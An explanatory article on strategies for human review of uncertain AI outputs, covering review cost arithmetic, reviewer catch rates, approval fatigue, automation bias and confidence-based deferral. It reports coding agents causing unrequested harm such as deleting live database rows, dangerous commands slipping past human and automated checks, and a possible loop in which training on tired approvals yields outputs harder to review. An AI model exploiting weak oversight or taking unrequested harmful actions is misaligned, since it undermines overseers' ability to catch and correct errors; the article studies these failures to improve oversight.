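# Human review strategies for uncertain AI outputs: sampling, deferral, draft modes and fallbacks

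## Why not every uncertain output can be reviewed

In human review, a person checks what an AI system produces and can stop, correct or reverse it. Companies rely on it when AI systems answer customers, read invoices or change computer settings, because the company is responsible for the systems' mistakes. The volume of output makes review difficult, since a language model writes a reply in seconds and a person may need minutes to check it.

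The software company Intercom says its customer service assistant, Fin, handles more than 2 million resolutions a week (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If each check took three minutes, checking them all would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 full-time staff. Checking only the most doubtful tenth would still take 250 people. AI agents also act through software tools, for instance by making a payment. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, says that continuous human oversight of all the work agents do "becomes impractical at scale".

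Companies therefore have to release some outputs, which means letting them take effect without a person's approval, as when a system sends a message, makes a payment or publishes a page. They still have to decide which outputs to release and how to limit the damage from any that are wrong.

### What "uncertain" means

An AI output is uncertain when some sign, available at the time, suggests that it is more likely than usual to be wrong. The sign might be a low confidence score, a missing source, or different answers when the system runs the same question twice. For example, when a customer asks an airline's assistant about the baggage allowance, the assistant retrieves one clear page and answers from it. When a customer asks whether they can claim a bereavement discount after the flight, the assistant may find only a general page on discounts that doesn't mention timing, and still produce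 a fluent answer. That second answer is uncertain because the page doesn't cover the question. An uncertain output can still be right, and many wrong outputs come with no warning sign.

The bereavement question comes from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot and read in its reply that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked from that reply ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so outsiders cannot tell whether a confidence score would have marked the reply as doubtful.

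The case also helps separate three questions that people often conflate: how likely an output is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, and whether that harm can be undone. Air Canada could pay back the money but could not undo the trip, which the tribunal accepted Moffatt would not have taken at the last minute at full fare.

A confidence score indicates only how likely an error is. An assistant's guess at holiday opening hours might be wrong one time in three, and the customer would have to call again. The same assistant might close the wrong customer's account only once in ten thousand attempts, but doing so could destroy records that nobody can restore. IMDA treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact, and lists reversibility among the factors that affect impact. For example, an agent can rebook a meeting it scheduled for the wrong day, but it cannot take back an email sent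 to an outside party.

Irreversible actions may be rare overall. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, examined nearly a million actions by agents built on the company's models and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. One of Anthropic's own models classified the actions, about half of which were software engineering. The share is probably far higher for customer-service assistants, because most of what they do is send emails to customers, which is the paper's example of an irreversible action.

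A consequential error is a wrong output whose release does serious or hard-to-reverse harm. Most of the effort in designing a review process goes into stopping these errors without having to check everything else.

### Calibration, coverage, residual risk and catch rate

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. If a system assigns 90% confidence to 100 replies and 90 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, it is overconfident.

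Overconfidence is common, including in recent models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol had a stated confidence of about 98% but was right about 82% of the time. The gap can be much wider on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a related model pick open mathematical conjectures for which it estimated at least a 50% chance of success. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved 10% of the conjectures. Choosing the most accurate model does not guarantee the best calibration. The most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated.

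A model can estimate its own accuracy well on average and still be far off on particular groups of cases. In *Act or Escalate?*, DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight mostly small or older models on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it chose to hand a case to a person. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but for some groups it was as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high. A company that looked only at the average would have trusted the model on cases where it was overconfident.

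The other three terms describe what happens once people start reviewing. Suppose the airline's assistant writes 200 replies in an hour and staff check 50 of them before they go out.

- Coverage is the share of outputs released without human review: 150 out of 200, or 75%.
- Residual risk is the error rate among those released outputs. If 3 of the 150 are wrong, it is 2%.
- Catch rate is the probability that a reviewer who sees a wrong output stops or corrects it. If 10 of the 50 reviewed replies are wrong and staff stop or correct 7, it is 70%.

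Customers in this example receive 6 wrong replies. Residual risk does not count 3 of them, because reviewers checked and approved those replies.

Selective prediction is the study of how coverage relates to residual risk. Usually, the system releases an output if its confidence is at least a threshold *t* and holds it back otherwise. Raising *t* lowers coverage and is meant to lower residual risk too. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets out this trade-off formally. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proves that coverage can never rise as the threshold rises, but notes that residual risk may not fall. It falls only if the confidence score separates right outputs from wrong ones. A system that assigns 95% confidence to every output and is right 95% of the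 time is perfectly calibrated on average, but its scores don't help a reviewer find the errors.

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much output reviewers had to check on six document tasks of the kind that regulated financial firms perform. When a tool stated no confidence, reviewers had no basis for choosing what to check, so they had to check all of its output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state a confidence, they still had to check 49%, with an allowed error rate of 1%. Errors stayed within that limit on unseen cases in 17 of 20 configurations.

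### Before release or after it

A reviewer can check an output before or after it takes effect. Review before release can prevent harm, but it delays every reviewed output, including the correct ones. Review after release avoids this delay but doesn't directly prevent harm, so it suits errors that staff can undo. It lets staff repair what they can and fix the system to improve later outputs.

IMDA describes how Dayos, an enterprise software company, divides its internal IT tickets into three tiers. Its agent handles 60% of them by itself, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a cross-section every two weeks. For another 30%, such as repairs to failed connections between systems, an engineer has to sign off before anything runs. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos sorted the tickets by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically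 review each step, not by how sure the agent was of its answer.

As people gain experience, they also approve less beforehand and step in more once work is under way. According to Anthropic, new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the figure is above 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

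Approval beforehand also preserves authority, which Aalto University's course text *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation* distinguishes from review's role of checking quality. A bank may want a named person to authorise a loan refusal even if that person rarely finds a mistake.

### The four strategies

There are four main alternatives to checking everything. Under deferral, a person decides selected cases in place of the system. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Nubank, a bank whose support assistants work autonomously and pass low-confidence conversations to staff. Under random sampling, people review outputs selected with a known probability, regardless of the system's confidence. Under draft-only generation, the system prepares an output that has no effect until a person sends or applies it. A fallback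 is a predefined safe behaviour that replaces the uncertain output, with or without a person's involvement, such as refusing an action by default when no supervisor is reachable.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule says when checking an output before release is worth the money:

**p × d × L > c**

Here *p* is the probability that this output is wrong, *d* is the catch rate, *L* is the loss if a wrong output is released, and *c* is the cost of one review, mostly the reviewer's time.

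The rule comes from comparing two expected costs. Releasing the output unchecked has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Reviewing it costs *c*, plus the expected loss from errors the reviewer misses, which is *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Review has the lower expected cost when *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to *c* < *pdL*. Lonkar derives a slightly more general version that uses a single term for the probability of error after review. The two versions agree if reviewers never introduce errors into correct outputs.

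Suppose a review costs $4 and catches 70% of errors. An answer about a refund has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an error would cost $300. Review saves 0.10 × 0.7 × $300 = $21 on average, so the answer is worth checking. An answer about opening hours has a 30% chance of being wrong, but an error would cost only $5. Review saves $1.05 on average, so the company should release the answer unchecked even though it is three times as likely to be wrong. Even if that answer were certain to be wrong, review would save only $3.50 on average, which is less than it costs. The refund answer is worth checking at any error probability above about 1.9%. This is why Lonkar concludes that no single confidence threshold is best for outputs with different stakes.

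Review is worthwhile only when it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces this idea to the "cost-loss model", citing work from 1977. In its example, which assumes a perfect reviewer, a 30% chance of a fault justifies review that costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not review that costs 40%. The same comparison works with time. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an experiment with an AI model as the reviewer, a full check took 27 minutes and an escaped error took 600, so checking was worthwhile when the error rate was above 27/600, or 4.5%.

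Poor calibration distorts this calculation. For an output with a stated confidence of 98% and a loss of $100 if wrong, the rule gives 0.02 × 0.7 × $100 = $1.40, which does not justify a $4 review. If the system is really right only 82% of the time, as in the GPT-5.6-sol example, the true figure is $12.60 and the company should have reviewed the output. DiSorbo and Ju prove that, with a perfect reviewer, expected cost rises with the size of the systematic bias in a system's confidence, in either direction.

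*L* is often the hardest number to estimate. The damages in the Air Canada case don't include the months of correspondence with the customer, the time spent on the defence, or the years of publicity. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) still used the ruling as a warning to businesses. Lonkar recommends estimating losses in money only where evidence supports it, and grading their severity otherwise.

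The rule also leaves out several things, including delay. The cost *c* covers the reviewer's time, but not the wait for the customer and everyone further back in the queue. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds this congestion cost, so an output needs a higher risk of error to justify a review when reviewers are busy.

Staff capacity also limits review. A rule that judges each output separately may send 5,000 outputs to review on a day when staff can properly handle 800. Lonkar deals with this by capping either the share of outputs sent to review or the total reviewer hours.

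The rule also counts only the error a review might stop and leaves out what the company learns from it. A company estimates *p* and *d* from its reviews, and even a review that finds no error improves those estimates, so it can make sense to review some outputs that fail the test.

### A workload for comparing the strategies

Comparing the strategies requires a common set of numbers. The figures below are invented, and chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

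A company's assistant produces 10,000 outputs a day. Of these, 9,000 are routine, such as replies about order status, and a wrong one costs $20 if released. The other 1,000 are consequential, such as refund decisions and account closures, and a wrong one costs $2,000 if released. The system flags 10% of each class as uncertain. The error rate is 20% among flagged outputs and 1% among the rest.

| Outputs | Number per day | Share wrong | Errors | Loss if all are released |
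|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Routine, flagged | 900 | 20% | 180 | $3,600 |
| Routine, not flagged | 8,100 | 1% | 81 | $1,620 |
| Consequential, flagged | 100 | 20% | 20 | $40,000 |
| Consequential, not flagged | 900 | 1% | 9 | $18,000 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **2.9%** | **290** | **$63,220** |

The 29 consequential errors are a tenth of the 290 total but account for about 92% of the loss. Flagging misses 90 errors, including 9 of the consequential ones.

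In every row of the table, a review costs $4 and catches 70% of errors. Using the same catch rate throughout is a simplification, because real reviewers catch a larger share of errors on some tasks than on others.

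## How many errors a human reviewer catches

Reviewers can realistically catch 70% of errors in some kinds of review, but far fewer in others. Radiologists at an American hospital caught 70% of the cancers that researchers slipped into their daily work. Software testers who approved or rejected an AI agent's commands stopped only 14% of the dangerous ones. Catch rates tend to fall when reviewers have many cases to review, when errors are rare, and when the system has already suggested an answer.

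### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, can ask for the user's permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment on how often people stop a dangerous command. In auto mode, the new default, an automated check judges each action instead of the user. If the check blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer route or asks the user.

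Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

Testers blocked only 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). In 800 cases the check blocked a command that the tester approved, and in 6 cases the tester blocked one that the check allowed. These figures imply that 110 commands got past both, so testers stopped only about 5% of the 116 commands that the check missed. If they had behaved the same way with the check in place, adding human review to the check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

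Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the testers' decline comes from comparing different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared.

At catch rates this low, a review may not be worth its cost. In the earlier refund example, a $4 review that catches 70% of errors saves $21 on average. At a catch rate of 13.6% it saves $4.08, barely more than the review costs, and at 5% it saves $1.50.

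The experiment has important limits. The testers worked in a test environment and not on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have assumed that no command could do real damage. Developers guarding their own code might do better, or they might do worse because nobody is evaluating them and they often have a deadline. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its published results don't show how many safe commands the check would have blocked, even though a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the automated check is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

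Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The users had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm in each session. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random, so they may have differed in experience or in the work they did. Both figures cover only flagged sessions, and the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower. The experiment is stronger evidence because the testers and the check judged the same commands.

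### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

An approval rate doesn't measure how many errors a reviewer catches, because if 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. A user may also reject a plan that has no mistakes because they have changed their mind about what they want. Still, the gap in approval rates is consistent with people thinking harder about a few substantial decisions than about a long series of small ones.

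Many users stop reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with coding agents and users' files. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for a sensible decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

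Giving people more to read doesn't necessarily solve this. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they often skip an agent's explanation of its reasoning because it is too long or takes too much attention. One said that following it closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

Approval fatigue also affects people who are careful in other ways. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or opening a sensitive file, without close review. This compares with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve actions with less scrutiny.

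Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, although the difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey relied on volunteers' self-reported habits, so it can't show what causes careless approval or how many bad actions they approved.

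### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect even an alert reviewer with plenty of time, because the suggestion changes how they see the case.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and grade each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong.

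| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives the share of wrong suggestions that radiologists replaced with the right grade, which is close to a catch rate. It may understate how often they noticed a problem, because a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion but choose another wrong grade. The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a company that measured only overall accuracy with a reliable system would hardly see the value of experience.

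The setup probably made the effect larger than it would be in a clinic. The AI system was not real, 30% of its suggestions in the main set were wrong, and the 10 correct ones at the start may have encouraged the radiologists to trust it. The study also compared mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, not readings with and without AI, so some of the 12 cases with wrong suggestions may have been harder.

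In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with AI markings and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with the false markings. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both conditions. Expertise therefore protected readers completely in this study but only partly in the mammography experiment, where the best group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

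People can show automation bias and still do better with AI overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI support. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, and their reading workload fell by 44%. But a good system can help on most cases and still mislead people on the few it gets wrong, which are the cases a review process is meant to catch.

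### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss something they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It is a problem for human review because an AI system's errors become rarer as the system improves.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancer stayed at about 1% of cases. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 mammograms in one sitting, with cancer in half of the cases.

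The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their daily work but only 12% of the same cancers in the later session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic, so many of the misses weren't due to poor images or a lack of skill. The two settings differed in how common cancer was, but the radiologists also knew that the later session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real.

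When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them, and the main cause seems to be that they want more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that this reluctance increases while the ability to tell targets from harmless items stays about the same. Across many experiments, making targets rarer raised the miss rate from about 10% to 30–40%, while false alarms usually fell. Professionals and novices show much the same pattern. Lapses of attention may also contribute. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most of the misses in a 60-person experiment to such lapses.

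People can miss a much larger share of targets when those targets are extremely rare. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looking for illegal items spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The frequency of each type of target mattered, so a reviewer who regularly sees wrong dates may still miss a rare reply that invents a company policy.

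All of these experiments used images, so the exact miss rates may not carry over to checking refund decisions. But a reviewer who has just read a hundred correct replies also has good reason to expect the next one to be correct. In the invented workload, 1% of the outputs that the system doesn't flag are wrong, which makes these errors about as rare as cancer was in the radiologists' daily work.

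### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that these problems reinforce one another, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than its user can read them. The user copes by making quick judgements, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because the agent does most of the work, the user also gets less practice and gradually loses the knowledge needed to spot mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983: as a system becomes able to do more, its operator becomes less prepared to take over when it fails.

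The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers may treat users' approvals as evidence that an agent did well, and use those approvals to train later versions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training would produce more such outputs, which would be harder to review properly. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a risk and don't claim to have measured it.

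The evidence for lasting harm to reviewers is limited. In one colonoscopy study, which Sánchez also reviews, doctors working without AI detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and 22.4% afterward. This was a single before-and-after comparison, and Sánchez concludes that such evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings of people who wrote essays with AI. Neither study tested whether people who supervise agents become worse at catching the agents' errors.

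One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only gives users results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. Still, some developers are already adapting. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) that developers configure agents in advance to avoid particular mistakes and revise plans with them before work begins. A low catch rate on permission prompts doesn't measure the errors this preparation prevents.

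### Evidence for the proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies. The evidence for them is uneven, and much of it comes from tasks other than supervising agents.

"Strategic friction" makes reviewers think before they approve, for instance by having them record their own answer before they see the system's. The paper cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI, although users may like these systems less. Simply slowing people down is less promising. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that a forced delay did not eliminate the low-prevalence effect in earlier work, though Caruso and colleagues cite another study in which it helped.

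"Decision design" reserves people's attention for decisions that need it. One method is a sandbox, a restricted environment where an agent can act without asking because it can't affect anything outside. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. This doesn't show that users read the remaining prompts more carefully, and the method works only if the sandbox is set up correctly. Another method is to have users approve a whole plan, which they seem to examine more closely. However, the agent may not follow the plan, and developers tend to assume it will.

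Better information may help too. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show what an agent changed in the code, were less likely to approve four types of risky action without close review. But these developers may just be more careful in general.

A company can use behavioural monitoring to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. It can track whether they are spending less time on each case or disagreeing with the system less often. It can also plant known errors and count how many they catch. Airports do this by projecting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of passengers' bags.

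Planted errors have the best experimental support of these measures, but they may help mainly with errors of the same kind. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only a tenth of the displays. They then added 50 trials with feedback. Half of these contained a T for one group of students, and all of them did for the other. The added trials improved detection in the ordinary trials, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the planted ones matched the kind that people later had to find. Planting wrong refund amounts might therefore help staff notice other wrong amounts but not invented policies.

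Other results are less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of seven remedies in an earlier set of experiments improved detection. That remedy, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

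Even if planted errors don't make reviewers more alert, they let a company measure reviewers' catch rate. The company knows where it planted the errors, so it can count how many of them reviewers catch. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge staff performance.

Training and practice exercises have weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching people to question AI outputs, but Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong model advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. Regular work without AI might preserve skills. The colonoscopy result suggests a need for it, but the study did not test whether it works.

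Changes to workload and scheduling include breaks, shifts and moving people between tasks. Mitchell and colleagues cite laboratory research on rest and vigilance. The testers' decline from 17% to 5% is consistent with long sessions being harmful, but Anthropic did not test whether a break would have restored their attention.

"Role design" means choosing reviewers with the right expertise and giving them reasons to do the job well. The mammography and aneurysm studies support using experts, since experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better than novices did. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers not benefit from approving an output or have to meet volume targets. These proposals are sensible, but the paper cites no experiment that tests them.

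### When extra reviews catch fewer errors

Because the catch rate depends on workload, adding reviews can make the existing ones worse. Suppose the company in the invented workload reviews only the 100 consequential outputs that its system flags, 20 of which are wrong. It then asks the same staff to review the other 900 consequential outputs as well, which contain 9 more errors. The reviewers now have ten times as many cases, and the share that is wrong has fallen from 20% to 2.9%. Suppose their catch rate drops from 70% to 40%:

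- 100 reviews: 20 errors × 70% = **14 errors caught**
- 1,000 reviews: 29 errors × 40% = **11.6 errors caught**

The company spends another $3,600 a day on reviews and lets through 2.4 more consequential errors, which cost it $4,800.

This outcome depends on the assumed catch rate of 40%. Reviewing all 1,000 outputs catches more errors if the catch rate stays above 14/29, or about 48%. The radiologists' rate fell from 88% to 70%. A proportional drop here would leave the catch rate at about 56%, and the company would catch about 16 errors instead of 14. The testers' rate fell from 17% to 5%. A drop in that proportion would leave the catch rate at about 21%, and the company would catch only about 6 errors.

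## Deferral: deciding which outputs go to a person

Reviewers catch fewer errors when they have too many cases, so a company has to choose which ones they see. Deferral automates that choice by releasing outputs whose confidence meets a threshold and sending the rest to a person. For the bereavement question, an airline's assistant might send an employee the question, its draft answer and the page it found, instead of replying to the customer.

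The confidence score matters most, because deferral beats picking cases at random only if wrong outputs tend to look more doubtful than right ones.

### Agreement among repeated answers

One way to detect uncertainty is to run the same question several times. A model that is guessing often gives different answers, so the share of runs that give the most common answer can serve as a confidence score. Numbers and multiple-choice answers are easy to compare. For free text, a program can group answers that mean the same thing and calculate semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains.

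Agreement between a model's repeated answers is not a reliable sign of correctness when the model makes the same mistake every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that students in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The students had not recorded the exact model versions, but Ding repeated part of the test with known versions and found the same overconfidence. The GPT-4.1 models are older, but a smaller check on Claude models up to Opus 4.7 showed a similar pattern.

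Many newer models reason at length before they answer, which can make their mistakes more consistent. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For the larger model on a set of 500 maths problems, the probability of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also reduced the number of errors, but asking the same question again was less likely to expose those that remained.

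Althoubi also describes a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues, which examined errors that a model repeats in all 15 of its answers. Semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one about 88% of the time when the model's wrong answers varied, but 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance, when the model repeated the same wrong answer.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

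A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Averaging these probabilities over an answer gives a confidence score with little extra computation, because the model already calculates them. But the probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. A model can express the same fact in many ways, which lowers the probability of each wording. The score also depends on the length of the answer.

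A higher score can even mean that an answer is more likely to be wrong. Althoubi found that in the smaller Qwen3 model, a high token probability predicted a right answer when reasoning was off and a wrong answer when it was on. A company that switched reasoning on and kept its old threshold would have sent reviewers the answers that were more likely to be right.

A company can also ask the model how confident it is. This works with any model, but the replies are often too high and too similar to be useful. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6-sol put almost all of its answers between 90% and 100%, so a threshold could do little to separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 showed more separation. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy on a ten-option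 test where they were right only 16–29% of the time. Their stated confidence was also 25 to 60 points above the confidence that their token probabilities implied.

Calibration varies a lot between models. In *ConfidenceBench*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 7 percentage points for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 but 34 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Scores can also be unusable or missing. When Ding asked GPT-4.1 mini for its confidence on 50 science questions, the software could extract a score for only 39. A deferral system needs a rule for such cases, and the cautious rule is to send them to a person.

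### A separate checking model

Another option is to have a model check the finished answer. The checker is given the question and answer and judges whether the answer is right, and the probability it assigns to "yes" becomes the score. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) tested this on two sets of maths problems with three fairly small open models, each checking its own answers. The paper compared the checker's verdict with the prediction of a probe, a small classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity during the check.

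A company that can review only 5% of answers will find about 5% of the errors if it picks the answers at random. Picking by the checker's verdict found 8% to 31% of the errors, depending on the model and the problems, and picking by the probe found 10% to 49%. The 10% was about the highest result possible in that test, because almost half of the answers were wrong and reviewing 5% of all answers could cover at most about 10% of the errors.

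The probe needs access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have. It also carries over poorly to new conditions. When Gulati and Wunder trained it on one set of problems and used it on the other, it ranked answers less accurately in all six tests, and the checker's ordinary verdict did better than the probe in five. They also changed the models' numerical precision and the limit on answer length, so the new problems may not have been the only cause of the drop. A company should retest its checker whenever it changes the model, the task or the settings.

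Adding more checking models may not help much if they make the same mistakes. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites a large evaluation in which raw agreement overstated how well checking models could tell good answers from bad. Ding found that in two of three comparisons, GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

### Choosing a threshold

The classic way to set the threshold is Chow's rule (1970), under which an output is deferred when its probability of error exceeds the cost of deferring divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $4 and a released error costs $100, the company should defer any output with more than a 4% chance of being wrong.

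That calculation assumes the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches 70% of errors, the threshold rises to 4 / (0.7 × 100), or about 5.7%. This is the earlier rule, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, solved for *p*.

In the invented workload, the threshold is about 29% for routine outputs and 0.3% for consequential ones. The system's flag doesn't depend on this difference. It marks 900 routine outputs as uncertain, but their 20% error rate is too low to justify a $4 review. It leaves 900 consequential outputs unmarked, although reviewing them would save an average of $14 each, even at a 1% error rate.

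Chow's rule needs roughly accurate probabilities. A company with a fixed number of reviews per day doesn't, because it can send the most doubtful outputs to reviewers until it reaches that number. Only the order of the scores matters, as Gulati and Wunder point out, and a badly overconfident system can still rank its outputs usefully. The company still needs to know roughly how many outputs to expect, because cases that arrive in bursts may have to wait.

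A risk–coverage curve helps a company compare thresholds. To draw one, the company takes outputs it knows to be right or wrong, sorts them from most to least confident, and calculates the error rate among the most confident 10%, 20%, and so on. The curve starts low and rises to the overall error rate at full coverage if the confidence score is useful, and is roughly flat if the score is useless.

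The table gives one point from each of four such curves, using Ding's results on the science questions. Each point shows the result if a company releases an answer when at least 80% of the runs agree. The models answered overlapping but not identical sets of questions.

| Model | Error rate if all answers are released | Coverage at 80% agreement | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
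| GPT-4.1 nano | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 42% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

Deferring 23% of GPT-4.1's answers lowered the error rate among the rest by only 4 percentage points. Deferral helped more with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but even its best result would be unacceptable in most products.

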